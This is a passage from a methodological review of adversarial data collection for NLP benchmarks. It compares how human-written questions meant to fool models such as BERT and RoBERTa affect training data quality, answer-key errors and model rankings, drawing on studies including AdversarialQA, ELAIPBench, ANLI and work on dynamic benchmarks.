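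The table shows 7 of the 20 settings. The last two columns give the word-overlap scores of a new model trained on each setting's data, one for the AdversarialQA test questions that people wrote against BERT and one for MRQA, a collection of question sets from other sources.

| Setting | Seconds per question | Verified failure rate | Minutes per verified failure | Score on AdversarialQA (BERT) | Score on MRQA |
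|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no assistant | 57 | 0.63% | 192 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, SQuAD assistant, target's worst questions first | 56 | 4.02% | 29 | 26.1 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial, no assistant | 62 | 1.86% | 81 | 34.2 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, SQuAD assistant, target's least confident first | 62 | 2.41% | 55 | 31.1 | 58.4 |
| Adversarial, AdversarialQA assistant, target's worst first | 64 | 6.30% | 21 | 34.9 | 56.7 |
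| The same, with suggested answers | 44 | 9.46% | 11 | 36.2 | 55.2 |
| AdversarialQA assistant, most probable first, with suggested answers | 39 | 5.63% | 16 | 40.3 | 55.9 |

Without an assistant, the bonus and the live model together tripled the failure rate, but only to about one question in 54. Writers spent a median of four seconds longer on each question, so most can't have been working much harder to win the bonus. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of seeing the model's answers, since writers got both or neither.

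The assistants, which took over much of the search for weaknesses from the writers, had a much larger effect. The best setting cut the time per verified failure from 81 minutes to 11. Writers who saw suggestions that the target model had answered badly fooled it more than twice as often as the unassisted adversarial writers, even with no bonus and no live model.

Software that ranks suggestions by the target model's failures will also move badly formed questions and wrong answers up its list, because the model's responses to them can count as failures. Bartolo and colleagues expected these suggestions to be of lower quality but hoped they would work as starting points. The writers and checkers then had to remove the faults. Three checkers looked at each question, with moderate agreement (kappa 0.46), and the team removed the work of people whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time.

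More failures didn't reliably mean better training data. Data from the ordinary setting with a 4% failure rate produced a worse model than data from the unassisted adversarial setting with a 1.9% rate. The gain that Bartolo and colleagues highlight, 6.1 points on the BERT part of AdversarialQA, came from using an assistant trained on AdversarialQA's questions. A model trained on the assistant's output could do well by learning the style of those questions rather than by understanding text better.

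The MRQA scores are consistent with the idea that suggestions narrow what people write. The unassisted adversarial questions produced the best score of all 20 settings, 58.8. The nine adversarial settings with suggested questions averaged 56.4, and the six with suggested answers as well averaged 55.8. But the closest assisted setting was 0.4 points behind, and with one set of questions per setting, some of the differences will be due to chance. A direct test would compare how varied the questions are, for example by checking how often different writers wrote nearly the same one.

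When writers chose the answer themselves, they requested an average of 0.73 suggestions per question from the assistant, so they must have written at least a quarter of the questions without one. They requested more (0.91) when the software suggested the answer too, and Bartolo and colleagues think the work then became more like approving questions than writing them.

People can run short of ideas when they write without software, so Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) tried several kinds of help in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*. Their seven original writers, all students or university staff, wrote German examples to fool a hate speech classifier. In the first round they worked unaided. In later rounds they checked translated English examples, checked newspaper sentences that the classifier had flagged as hateful, and edited earlier examples so that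 the correct label changed.

To compare the sources, the team trained classifiers with 800 examples from each round and tested them on a separate set of short constructed cases. The newspaper sentences were nearly all harmless, and training on them cut the classifier's accuracy on direct threats from 94% to 67%. With 800 examples drawn from all four rounds, accuracy was 87%. Mixing the sources gave the most consistent improvement across the tests. Relying on one source of suggestions can therefore skew a model even when every label is right, and combining sources reduces the skew.

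These writers worked a set number of hours at well above the minimum wage. They fooled the classifier with 41% of their unaided examples, so a bonus for each example that fools the model isn't always necessary. The rate isn't comparable with Bartolo's 1.86% because the task was different and the classifier was weaker. The instructions told writers to avoid borderline cases of hate speech, and a second person agreed with about 90% of their first-round labels.

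In all these projects, the researchers chose the suggestions and knew who received them. A writer who privately asks a chatbot for ideas could cause the same narrowing without leaving a record. *ProfBench* banned its writers from using language models, but such a rule is hard to enforce when people work from home.

### ELAIPBench and a bonus for beating the checker

In *ELAIPBENCH* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a question's writer earned most when a human checker got it wrong. The project collected 403 multiple-choice questions about 137 research papers on AI. All 20 people involved had published in the field. Ten wrote questions, four were evidence verifiers and six were answer verifiers.

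The writer first had to produce a question that three language models answered incorrectly. The evidence verifier then tried to answer it from passages the writer had selected from the paper. If the verifier's answer matched the key, both earned a bonus of 30 yuan (about $4). Otherwise, neither earned the bonus, and the writer had to revise the question or the evidence. Finally, the answer verifier tried the question with the whole paper, without being shown which passages the writer had selected, and the result determined the difficulty level and the bonuses.

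| | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer verifier's result | Right within 20 minutes | Right, but slower | Wrong |
| Writer's bonus | None | 30 yuan | 60 yuan |
| Answer verifier's bonus | 30 yuan | None | None |
| Number of questions | 85 | 109 | 209 |
| Average score of seven models answering without reasoning | 80% | 76% | 0.5% |
| Range over all 21 model settings | 32–86% | 11–80% | 0–0.96% |

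A score near zero is much worse than guessing. Each question has four options. On a single-answer question, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. The other questions have two or three right options, which makes ten possible answers (six pairs and four sets of three), so a guess is right 10% of the time. The answer verifiers' accuracy on each type implies that 38 of the hard questions have one right option and 171 have several. The expected number of lucky guesses is

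38 × 0.25 + 171 × 0.10 = 26.6,

or 12.7% of the 209 hard questions. No model got more than two right. The chance of guessing that badly is less than one in a billion, so something was steering the models away from the recorded answers.

Wrong answer keys would produce this pattern. If the key is wrong, a competent answer verifier disagrees with it, so the question enters the test as hard, and competent models are then marked wrong on it too. This is an inference from the published scores, and nobody has confirmed it by checking the questions.

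Tempting wrong options could also push models below chance, but they seem unlikely to explain this result. The instructions told writers to include misleading phrasing and partial truths in all the questions, including the easy and moderate ones. The same three models had also got those questions wrong, yet the seven models in the table answered more than three-quarters of them correctly. Misleading options would have to work on almost every model in one group of questions and on very few in the other, even though only one person's answer separates the groups.

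People make careless mistakes, so some of the hard questions should be ordinary ones that the answer verifier missed. Verifiers also had a reason to give up early, since they earned nothing after 20 minutes. Models would be expected to get about 76% of such questions right, as they did with the moderate ones, but their scores on the hard questions are so low that the whole group could include only about three. That is surprisingly few. Wrong answer keys don't easily explain it either, because nearly all 209 would have to be wrong. A fault in how the software stored or scored those answers would fit the figures better, as would a difficulty rating that also took models' answers into account.

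The evidence verifiers are the main reason to doubt that so many keys are wrong. On every question, at least one verifier had matched the key, and matching a wrong set of options by luck is unlikely. But the verifiers worked from passages that the writer had chosen, which might support an option that the rest of the paper contradicts. They also earned a bonus for giving the writer's answer and nothing for showing that it was wrong. On 38% of the questions, the first evidence check failed, and the writer revised the question or the evidence until a verifier agreed. Dai and colleagues kept the participants anonymous to each other to prevent collusion.

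When an answer verifier answered a question wrongly, no one rechecked the answer key. Dai and colleagues later examined 30 questions that models had answered wrongly, but they assumed the keys were correct and classified every error as one of three kinds of model failure.

At least one published example has a doubtful answer key. It is about *Astute RAG* (2024), a paper on language models that look up documents before answering. The question is which approach best deals with flawed search results, and the key lists options B and D. In B, the model combines its own knowledge with the documents and resolves conflicts between them. In D, it answers from its own knowledge and then uses the documents only as a check, "without actively integrating conflicting information". According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), the method starts by having the model write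 passages from memory, which resembles D, but then merges them with the retrieved passages and looks for conflicts. That fits B and contradicts the quoted part of D. The example has no published difficulty level, so it may not be one of the 209.

Dai and colleagues report that the best model scored 39.95%, "far below human performance" of 48.14%, but this result depends on the hard questions. Questions were rated easy or moderate only if the answer verifier got them right, so the human figure is the 194 easy and moderate questions divided by the total of 403. Without the hard questions, the best model's score rises to 82%, and the human score is 100% by definition. Neither comparison measures how well people read the papers, which would require new readers to answer the questions.

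*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar procedure with safer incentives. Its 97 writers wrote four-option questions about long documents, and three language models tried to answer each one. A reviewer then answered the question, saw the key and the evidence, and judged whether the key was fully correct. Writers earned 100 yuan only if the question passed, plus 50 if at least two of the models had failed and the reviewer couldn't solve it within ten minutes. Reviewers earned 25 yuan per review whatever they decided, so they lost no money by rejecting a wrong key. They rejected 4% of submissions for wrong answers.

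The scores on this test look like those of hard questions with mostly correct answer keys. Reviewers got 25.1% of the hard questions right, the same as guessing, partly because of how the team defined "hard". The weakest model answering directly scored 24.8%, also about chance, and the best scored 52.1%. The team checked 70 questions from the whole test and found 68 fully correct. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%, and the rate among the hard questions could be higher. Even so, none of these scores is close to the zero seen in ELAIPBench.

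Anyone with the right expertise could check the ELAIPBench questions for flaws, because Hugging Face's *ELAIPBench Dataset* makes all 403 public, along with the answer keys, the evidence and the papers. The release doesn't list difficulty levels, but about half of any random sample should be hard questions. AI researchers could answer the sample without seeing the keys, then examine every answer that differs from the key. If the hard questions are sound, the researchers should accept the key in many of those cases once they have read the evidence.

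## Controlled experiments on what models learn from adversarial data

Adversarial collection costs more per example than ordinary collection, so it is worth using for training only if it produces better models. Two experiments from 2021 compared the two directly, one over a single round and the other over twenty. Both used BERT, RoBERTa and similar models released between 2018 and 2020, which are far weaker than current ones. The closest later test used GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, but with a selection of existing examples instead of newly written ones.

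### One round with randomly assigned writers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, recruited 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that BERT would get wrong, another did the same for ELECTRA, a slightly stronger model, and the third saw no model. All three worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. For each passage, a writer wrote five questions and highlighted the answers in the text.

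Every writer earned $0.75 per set of five questions. Writers in the two adversarial groups earned another $0.15 each time the model appeared to fail, so five failures doubled their pay. The software identified these failures with the 40% word-overlap rule, and the bonus didn't depend on a checker. Other crowdworkers reviewed about a fifth of the questions, and the team discarded all of a writer's work if at least 20% of their reviewed questions were faulty. A writer's work could therefore stay in the data even if one in six of their reviewed questions had a wrong answer key.

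Each group produced about 50,000 questions, which the team used to build matched training sets. For example, if BERT failed on three of the five questions that an adversarial writer had asked about a passage, those three went into the first set. Three of the same five, chosen at random, went into the second set, and three questions that an ordinary writer had asked about the same passage went into the third. Each set had 11,330 questions. The team built three more sets of 14,556 questions each in the same way from ELECTRA's failures. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set and measured exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the answer key.

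Training on adversarial data improved scores on adversarial tests. One part of AdversarialQA consists of questions written to make RoBERTa fail. A RoBERTa model scored 12.8% on this part when trained on ordinary questions and 21.9% when trained instead on questions BERT had gotten wrong. The gains on the other two parts were 10.2 and 6.3 points.

On all 12 datasets from other sources, however, BERT scored lower after training on questions it had gotten wrong than after training on ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues found the difference statistically significant on 9 of them. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, BERT scored 23.5% instead of 35.1%.

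BERT's scores may be unreliable, though. It averaged 33% over the 12 outside datasets when trained on 11,330 ordinary questions, but only 17% when trained on 14,556 questions from the same group. More data of the same kind shouldn't halve a model's accuracy, so something else about the training probably differed. ELECTRA's average fell similarly, from 36% to 21%. RoBERTa's was stable, at 44% and 46%, so its results are the safest to use. The table gives RoBERTa's average exact match over AdversarialQA's three parts and over the 12 outside datasets.

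| RoBERTa's training questions | AdversarialQA | Outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Defeated BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random, by the same writers | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary, same passages | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Defeated ELECTRA | 30.2 | 43.4 |
| Random, by the same writers | 30.6 | 45.0 |
| Ordinary, same passages | 25.1 | 45.6 |

Training on adversarial questions that had fooled BERT lowered RoBERTa's scores on the outside datasets by 5.9 points, and training on those that had fooled ELECTRA lowered them by 2.3 points. BERT's scores fell by 9.8 points when it was trained on the questions that had fooled it.

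### Successful questions and random ones

Models generally did better when trained on a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions than when trained only on those that had fooled the target model. RoBERTa scored higher with the random sample on all 12 outside datasets, whichever target model the writers had faced, and about the same on AdversarialQA. The main exception was ELECTRA trained on questions written against ELECTRA, which did slightly better with the successful questions. Kaushik and colleagues suggested that trying to fool a model may affect the data more than succeeding does.

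This comparison can't fully separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding, because most of the randomly drawn questions also fooled the model. The 11,330 questions that fooled BERT came from 3,412 passages, an average of 3.3 of the five questions per passage. If the same number is drawn at random from each passage's five, at least two-thirds of the draw should also have fooled BERT. For ELECTRA, the share is about three-quarters. BERT's results fit this estimate, since it got only 29.6% of the random test questions exactly right.

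So the "random" set consists mostly of questions that fooled the model, plus up to a third that it had answered correctly. Including those easier questions, which a filter for model failures would have discarded, raised RoBERTa's average score on outside data by 4.6 points, even though the total number of questions stayed the same.

BERT also did poorly on the ordinary questions, getting 32.5% exactly right, only about 3 points more than on the random adversarial ones. The passages themselves seem to have been difficult. This limits how much the matched sets can tell a team deciding how to spend its budget, which would want to know whether all 50,000 adversarial questions train a better model than all 50,000 ordinary ones, including those about easier passages.

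Bartolo and colleagues' experiment on writing assistants comes closer to answering that, because they kept every valid question, including those the target model answered correctly. Fewer than 2% of the unassisted adversarial questions fooled the target model, yet a model trained on them scored higher than one trained on ordinary questions when both were tested on MRQA, which also supplied Kaushik's outside datasets. Some of the difference may be chance, but the two experiments together suggest that the main harm comes from discarding the questions a model got right, and that asking people to try to fool a model does little harm or even helps.

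### Three explanations for the worse results

Wrong answer keys are an obvious possible explanation, because writers earned the bonus whether or not their keys were right. BERT appeared to get about 13,600 of the 50,000 questions written against it wrong, or 27%. If 5% of all the keys were wrong and BERT disagreed with 95% of those, the formula for error enrichment implies that about 17% of the questions BERT appeared to get wrong would have wrong keys, compared with roughly 12% of the random set and 5% of the ordinary one. RoBERTa's outside scores fall in the order these rates would predict.

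But wrong answer keys can be only part of the explanation. They should lower a model's score on every test, and the same training data improved RoBERTa's score on AdversarialQA. Kaushik and colleagues didn't measure the error rate in each set separately. Having experts answer a few hundred questions from each would provide an estimate.

Some successful questions are faulty in other ways. One published example is "What is Lothal and its ancient location?" The question needs two answers, but the writer could highlight only one stretch of text, so a model that gave one of them correctly could still be marked wrong. Another writer asked readers to find the largest number in the passage and then pick one that was "one digit less", although the instructions ruled out questions about the passage's structure. Checking removed most, but not all, questions of that kind.

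Direct evidence supports the second explanation, a narrower range of questions. The table counts questions by their first word in sets of 1,130 that the team held back from training.

| First word | Defeated BERT | Random, same writers | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

Kaushik and colleagues suggest that writers learned to stop asking for dates and names because BERT was good at finding them. Writers in the adversarial group asked fewer "when" questions than ordinary writers did, and keeping only the questions BERT got wrong halved the number that remained. The resulting training set has a third as many questions about dates as the ordinary one.

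The narrower range can help when a test has a similar emphasis. DROP, one of the 12 outside datasets, was also collected adversarially, and its questions require counting, comparing and calculating from a passage. On DROP, RoBERTa scored 34.1% after training on the questions BERT got wrong, 38.1% after training on the random ones and 24.4% after ordinary training. In samples of 100 questions from each set, 11 of those BERT got wrong, 18 of the random ones and 7 of the ordinary ones required numerical reasoning. This difference can't be the whole reason, because the samples from the ELECTRA experiment contained about equal numbers of such questions (8, 9 and 10), yet RoBERTa still did better on DROP with the adversarial data.

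The third possibility, that people write worse training questions simply because they are trying to defeat a model, has the least support. Compared with ordinary questions, the random adversarial ones lowered RoBERTa's average on outside datasets by 1.3 points when written against BERT and 0.6 when written against ELECTRA. They raised its AdversarialQA average by 9.2 and 5.5 points, respectively. The harm from trying to defeat a model is probably even smaller than these losses, since most of the "random" questions had also fooled the model.

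A better test would first correct the answer keys in all three sets and compare the models again. It would then draw adversarial questions in the same proportions of "what", "who" and "when" as the ordinary ones. A gap that closed after the first step would be due to wrong keys, while one that closed only after the second would be due to the mix of question types.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

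When data collection has only one round, a model can't learn from its failures and then face new attacks. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on a natural language inference task with only two labels, for whether or not a passage entails a hypothesis. To make 20 rounds affordable, they used just ten passages from scientific, biographical, historical and fictional books.

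The team collected data under three conditions, with different writers in each. In the first, writers saw no model. In the second, they faced the same RoBERTa model throughout. In the third, the team retrained that model after every round on all the data collected so far. Writers submitted 550 hypotheses per round in each condition, and those facing a model earned a bonus only for verified model failures. At least three other people labelled every hypothesis. The team kept it if all three agreed on its label, or if four out of five did after an initial disagreement.

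The experiment added verified hypotheses to the training data whether or not they had fooled the model. By the end, each condition had about 7,000 of these hypotheses, or about 700 per passage.

For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new examples about the same ten passages, without a model. The team dropped 21 of these because too few crowdworkers chose the intended label. People labelled the remaining examples correctly 93.2% of the time.

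Ordinary data produced the best model over the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds the best model was the one trained on data written against the updated model. It scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on data written against the fixed model scored between the two. All three differences were statistically significant.

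Wallace and colleagues looked for reasons in the hypotheses. The table gives some of their measurements and the score of ALBERT, a stronger model they later trained on each set.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified hypotheses | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Different word pairs, in samples of equal size | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Average words per hypothesis | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
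| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of the more common label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| ALBERT's score on the expert test | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

Writers who faced the updated model used more varied language and longer sentences. In round 20, an ordinary writer wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret, a fact stated in the passage. A writer facing the updated model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which a reader has to infer from the family details.

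The evidence on annotation artefacts is weaker than it looks. A model that saw only the hypotheses did about 6 points worse on the updated-model data than on the ordinary data, but the labels in the ordinary data were also less balanced, which makes guessing easier. The model's accuracy exceeded the share of the more common label by 16.9 points on the ordinary data and 15.1 points on the updated-model data. Because each passage had some 700 hypotheses, the model could also have learned facts about Faraday from other training examples, and such knowledge isn't an annotation artefact.

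The expert test may also favour adversarial data a little. Its writers worked without a model, but they loosely based their range of challenges on the categories that Williams and colleagues had developed by studying ANLI examples that had fooled a model.

Adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, so we should compare 10 rounds of adversarial data with 20 rounds of ordinary data. Wallace and colleagues concluded that adversarial data was still better value, because ordinary data soon stopped improving the model.

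### Reconciling the two experiments

Kaushik's results seem to favour ordinary data and Wallace's adversarial data, largely because the tests were different. Wallace tested on expert examples about the same passages as the training data, whereas Kaushik tested on outside datasets with different passages and kinds of question. Wallace and colleagues also used two outside tests: HANS, which detects models that rely on shared words, and a part of MultiNLI with types of text that don't appear in its training data. All three conditions gave about the same accuracy on both, and none did noticeably better than the starting model. So neither experiment found a general benefit outside the kind of data that writers had worked on.

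The number of rounds also matters, since ordinary data was ahead early in Wallace's experiment as well. The number of examples alone can't explain the difference, because Kaushik's smallest training set was larger than any of Wallace's. But Kaushik's data had about three questions per passage, while Wallace's had hundreds of examples for each. Writers soon run out of simple statements about a passage, so ordinary writers who have to produce hundreds will tend to repeat each other, while adversarial writers have a reason to look for something new.

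Retraining the target model explains only part of the difference. Wallace's fixed-model condition, like Kaushik's, used one unchanging target, and it still beat ordinary data by round 20. The other likely reasons are that Wallace and colleagues checked every example and also kept those that hadn't fooled the model. An experiment that varied those two choices separately, on many passages, could show how much each contributes.

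### Why further rounds may stop helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out what repeated rounds of adversarial data collection can guarantee under ideal conditions. In their mathematical model, developers start each round by training a classifier that errs on at most a share ε of the current data. Writers then find every case the classifier gets wrong. The next round's data is an equal mix of the starting data and the errors from each round so far. After the last round, all the classifiers vote on each case.

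If the labels are all correct and the starting data is typical of the cases that matter, three rounds reduce the error from ε to roughly ε². We can see why by counting the errors that any two classifiers share:

- The first classifier errs on at most ε of cases. These errors make up half of the second classifier's data, so the second can get at most 2ε of them wrong. The two share errors on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of cases.
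- The third classifier's data has three equal parts, so it can err on at most 3ε of any part. It shares at most ε × 3ε = 3ε² with the first classifier.
- The second classifier errs on at most 2ε of all cases, so the third shares at most 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² with it.

A majority vote of three classifiers is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. So if each classifier errs on a fraction ε of its data, the vote errs on at most 11ε² of cases. When ε is 1%, that limit is 0.11%.

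More rounds may not improve on this, because each old set of errors becomes a smaller part of the data. By round 20, each round's data makes up only 5% of the total, so a classifier that is allowed 5% error could get one round's data completely wrong and still meet its target. It can therefore repeat errors that earlier rounds had corrected. Shirali and colleagues proved that in some cases the error stays at ε²/8 or higher, however many rounds there are. A more elaborate scheme, with nine rounds in three linked groups, guarantees an error of about ε³.

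These are worst cases, so the team also ran simulations on CIFAR-10 images and SNLI sentences. Instead of collecting new examples from writers, they gave extra weight to the examples each classifier got wrong. They had removed every example that an initial classifier mislabelled, so a perfect score was possible, but the error still levelled off above zero.

Unreliable labels make the outlook worse. Suppose 5% of cases have one of two labels assigned at random, and the classifier gets 1% of the others wrong. It will disagree with half of the random labels, or 2.5% of all cases, compared with about 1% from real mistakes. More than 70% of the apparent errors that writers find would then come from random labels, and these cases go into the next round's training data. Shirali and colleagues proved that as this error enrichment repeats each round, such cases can come to make up a substantial share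 of the data.

Wallace's results don't contradict the theory, although adversarial data did better only after the fourth round. Rounds in the theory are much larger than real ones, in which writers find a few hundred examples and never every error. Wallace and colleagues also tested a single model trained on all the data so far, rather than taking a vote among several. They stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy was levelling off, with the best model still almost 9 points below people. The theory predicts that progress can stall, but writers running out of new things to say about ten passages would have the same effect.

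### Adding adversarial data to ordinary data

A team can add adversarial examples to a large ordinary dataset instead of choosing one or the other. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by combining their new questions with the 23,100 existing ones they had used to train the target models. The table again gives RoBERTa's average exact match.

| Added to the 23,100 existing questions | AdversarialQA | Outside datasets |
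|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| 11,330 that defeated BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| 11,330 random, by the same writers | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| 11,330 ordinary | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Adding only successful questions made RoBERTa worse on the outside datasets than adding nothing. Adding random questions worked much better. Compared with adding ordinary questions, it raised the score on AdversarialQA by 8.3 points and lowered it by 0.7 elsewhere, which is worthwhile for a system that people will try to fool. With the questions written against ELECTRA, all three additions raised the outside average, to 48.3 for the successful questions, 49.1 for the random ones and 49.9 for the ordinary ones.

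Goldzycher and colleagues saw larger gains when they added their German adversarial examples to ordinary hate speech data from the web. The classifier's score rose by 18 to 20 points on both their own adversarial test and HateCheck, a set of short constructed cases, and fell slightly on ordinary web text. Much of the gain on HateCheck came from recognising harmless sentences as harmless. The classifier went from correctly labelling 36% of neutral statements that mentioned groups such as migrants or Muslims to correctly labelling 94%.

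The web data evidently had too few harmless sentences about these groups, and adversarial writers found the gap. But the team did not test adding the same number of newly written ordinary examples. Some of the improvement may have come from having more data, or from having people write harmless sentences about these groups, whether or not they were trying to fool the model.

### Filtering for failures with GPT-4o-mini

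Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, tested a failure filter on a newer model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained the finished model further) on 10,000 examples from SNLI. They then replaced some of these with an equal number of SNLI examples that the fine-tuned model had got wrong, and fine-tuned the original model on the new set. Nobody wrote the examples to fool the model, so the experiment separates the effect of the filter from that of adversarial writing.

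| Examples swapped in | Wrong labels among 50 inspected | Harder outside tests | Easier outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Those the model got wrong | 54% | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| Those the model was least sure about | 24% | 61.1% | 80.3% |

The examples that the model got wrong gave no benefit, and the reviewing researcher disagreed with the labels of more than half of those inspected. This is close to the result of the error enrichment formula. GPT-4o-mini got about 92.5% of SNLI's test examples right, so keeping only its failures would leave about 7.5%. If 4% of all labels are wrong and the model disagrees with every one of them, wrong labels make up 4/7.5, or 53%, of what remains. The match is partly luck, since 4% of 50 is only two examples and some of the disagreements are matters of opinion, but we should expect an effect of about this size with an accurate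 model.

Choosing the examples that the model was least sure about worked better. About a third of the swapped-in examples were the same under both methods, but the error rate was less than half as high. With five training runs per method, the gain on the harder tests could have been due to chance. Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 runs and found the gain statistically significant.

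GPT-4o-mini scored 64.8% on the harder tests without fine-tuning, and all the fine-tuned versions did worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell even further, from 76.9% to 65.9%, after training on 10,000 ordinary SNLI examples. BERT and RoBERTa couldn't answer questions without training for the task, so the earlier experiments only had to compare the two kinds of training data. A repeat with current models would also need to check whether either kind makes the model better than it was without fine-tuning.

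## Comparisons across models and the question of fairness

A test made only of one model's failures can misrank models even when every answer key is right. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of a large pool of questions correctly, and a researcher keeps only the questions that A got wrong. A scores 0 on this test because the researcher removed everything it could answer. B's score depends on how often the two models fail on the same questions:

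B's score = 1 − (share of the pool that both fail) / (share that A fails).

Suppose models A and B each fail on 20% of a pool of examples, and a test consists only of the examples A fails. A scores 0% on this test. If the models' errors are independent, both fail on 4% of the pool (20% of 20%), so B scores 1 − 4/20, or 80%. If B fails on half of A's failures, it scores 50%. Either way, B looks far better than A, and a test made from B's failures would make A look better by the same amount.

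Leaving A out of the ranking doesn't make the comparison between the other models fair. Suppose A answers 80% of the pool correctly, and the test set contains only the questions it got wrong. C answers 70% of the pool correctly, with errors independent of A's, so it also scores 70% on the test set. D, a newer version of A, answers 90% of the pool correctly, but all its errors are on questions that A also got wrong, so it scores 50%. C ranks above D although it makes three times as many errors on the full pool.

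### The targets' scores on ANLI

ANLI's results show this effect. Its first round targeted BERT, and the next two targeted RoBERTa models. The table gives accuracy on each round's test set and on MultiNLI, a non-adversarial dataset. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (round 1's target) | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
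| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| BERT | All, including ANLI | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | All, including ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | All, including ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

The first two models, BERT and RoBERTa, had the same training data. RoBERTa beats BERT by 4 points on MultiNLI and by 48 on the round that targeted BERT. On rounds 2 and 3, which targeted RoBERTa models, it scores 3.5 and 6.7 points below BERT and does worse than guessing. Writers never faced this particular RoBERTa model, so they must have found weaknesses that RoBERTa models share, as Nie and colleagues also concluded. The models that the writers did face in those rounds scored 19.3% and 20.4%. They scored above zero because an example that fooled one of the several RoBERTa models in use didn't always fool the others.

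Nie and colleagues also write that the RoBERTa targets are "outperformed by both BERT and XLNet" on rounds 2 and 3. Their figures support this, but the round 3 comparison is unfair because BERT and XLNet had trained on that round's data and the RoBERTa target had not. XLNet still beats the fully trained RoBERTa, by 1.8 points on round 2 and 3.9 on round 3, but BERT is slightly behind it. A second BERT model, trained without the fact-checking dataset FEVER, is ahead by 0.1 and 1.7 points. The test sets have only 1,000 and 1,200 examples, so gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

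The table does show that RoBERTa's lead over BERT falls from 5 points on MultiNLI and 16 on round 1 to less than 1 on rounds 2 and 3, which targeted RoBERTa. The lead may also have shrunk because RoBERTa scored less than three points higher on those rounds with the passages than without them, which left little room for a model that was better at using them to pull ahead.

### Three targets of rising strength

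In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran a cleaner comparison, in which crowdworkers did the same task against three different models. The crowdworkers fooled BiDAF, an older and much weaker system, with 59% of their questions, BERT with 47% and RoBERTa with 44%. The team collected 12,000 successful questions against each model. Later experiments on training used the resulting question set, AdversarialQA, as a test.

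Each target model therefore has no exact matches on the test questions collected against it. The team then retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The new copies got 12%, 19% and 16% of the test questions exactly right. The original models had missed those questions because of chance in one training run rather than a lasting weakness.

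People also scored lower on the later sets. The average word overlap (F1) between a checker's answer and the answer key was 78.5 on BiDAF's set, 76.9 on BERT's and 73.7 on RoBERTa's. The questions may have been harder or the answer keys less reliable, and Bartolo and colleagues acknowledged that these explanations are hard to separate.

The next table compares BERT and RoBERTa on each set, using F1 averaged over ten training runs.

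| Training data | Model | SQuAD | BiDAF's set | BERT's set | RoBERTa's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| SQuAD | RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| SQuAD and all three sets | BERT | 87.2 | 71.0 | 62.2 | 54.2 |
| SQuAD and all three sets | RoBERTa | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

BERT and RoBERTa score almost the same on SQuAD. After ordinary training, RoBERTa leads by 3.8 points on the questions written against BiDAF, which targeted neither model. Its lead doubles to 7.6 points on the questions written against BERT, but it trails BERT by 2.2 points on those written against RoBERTa. After training on all three sets, RoBERTa's lead on the BERT set shrinks to about the size of its lead on the BiDAF set, but it still trails by 1.5 points on the RoBERTa set.

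Questions written against a weak model can still help to train a strong one. After training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 on the set written against it. After training on 10,000 questions written against BiDAF, it scored 39.9 on the same set, nearly as high as the 41.0 it reached after training on questions written against RoBERTa. The BiDAF questions also lowered its SQuAD score less, to 80.0, compared with 72.1 after training on the RoBERTa questions. BiDAF learned little or nothing from any of the three sets.

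As a test, however, BiDAF's set aged quickly. RoBERTa's best score on it, 74.1, is already close to the 78.5 that people reached.

### Eighteen models as filters

With three targets, it is hard to tell how much a ranking depends on the choice of target. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18, which was feasible because software selected the examples. They started with four ordinary datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. A method called AFLite trained many simple classifiers on the target model's internal representations of the examples. It dropped the test examples that enough of these classifiers got right, and repeated this until few examples qualified for removal.

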